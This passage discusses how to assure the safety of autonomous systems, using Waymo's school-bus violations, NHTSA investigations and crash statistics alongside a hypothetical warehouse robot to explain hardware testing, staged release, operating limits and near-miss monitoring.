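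Both statements can be true. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished installing the fix, while NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for almost another year. More than half of the incidents could fall in that longer period even if they had become much rarer per mile. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the public can't calculate the rate because the total is hidden in the filing. The fix evidently didn't end the violations, but investigators still have to establish whether the later ones had the same cause.

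### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars have had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

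This is strong evidence about injuries, and much better than any number of simulated runs, because real crashes don't depend on a simulator. But the figures don't count cases where a vehicle passes a school bus without hitting anyone. A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still break an important rule repeatedly. The first 100 million miles were also driven before the August release, so they couldn't have shown what it would do. Nor were they enough to settle the question of deaths, because Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million miles without a death.

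A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is harder to classify. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo, quoted by Blad, says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo is right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph.

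The comparison starts when the child appears, with both drivers at the same speed. NHTSA is also asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The same question applies to the warehouse robot, which entered the blind corner at 1.5 m/s.

### Hardware tests, staged release and limits in use

Before the warehouse robot works among people, its makers would have to measure its stopping distance with the heaviest load, on dry and wet floors, and test its sensors on dark clothing and clear film. They could also use hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real control computer to simulated sensors. This can expose processing delays that a pure simulation leaves out, such as the 0.04 s delay in the earlier wet-floor example.

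A staged release then limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. The robot might start in a closed aisle, then work alongside a shift of trained staff, and only later work throughout the building. The stages are usually too short to prove much about rare events. A single robot with 500 encounters a day needs 300 days without a contact to show that contacts happen less than once in 50,000 encounters.

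Limits on how the robot may operate can reduce risk before anyone understands a fault. For example, a simple device separate from the policy can enforce the speed limit at blind corners suggested earlier, and an engineer can test that device on the real robot in an afternoon. The safety case then depends less on how the policy behaves in millions of situations.

Austin's school district demanded a limit of this kind: Waymo was to stop driving there from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the software was ready. Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News. The restriction would have removed most of the danger to pupils without any repair, but it would also have removed hours of service in which, by the company's figures, its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo did use a temporary measure in a later recall, in May 2026, because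 its cars could slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. Every affected car had received an interim remedy by the time of the filing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Monitoring has to cover more than collisions. The new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and store safety-relevant data. NHTSA already requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but the Waymo cars that passed school buses hit nobody. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it listed in its summary one incident from a news report and none from Waymo's regular reports. Cameras on the buses and Waymo's own monitoring revealed other cases. A warehouse operator who logs only contacts would have no record of the times the robot stopped 5 cm from someone. Those near misses are the best source of new scenarios, because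 each one involved a combination of speed, floor and view that actually occurred.
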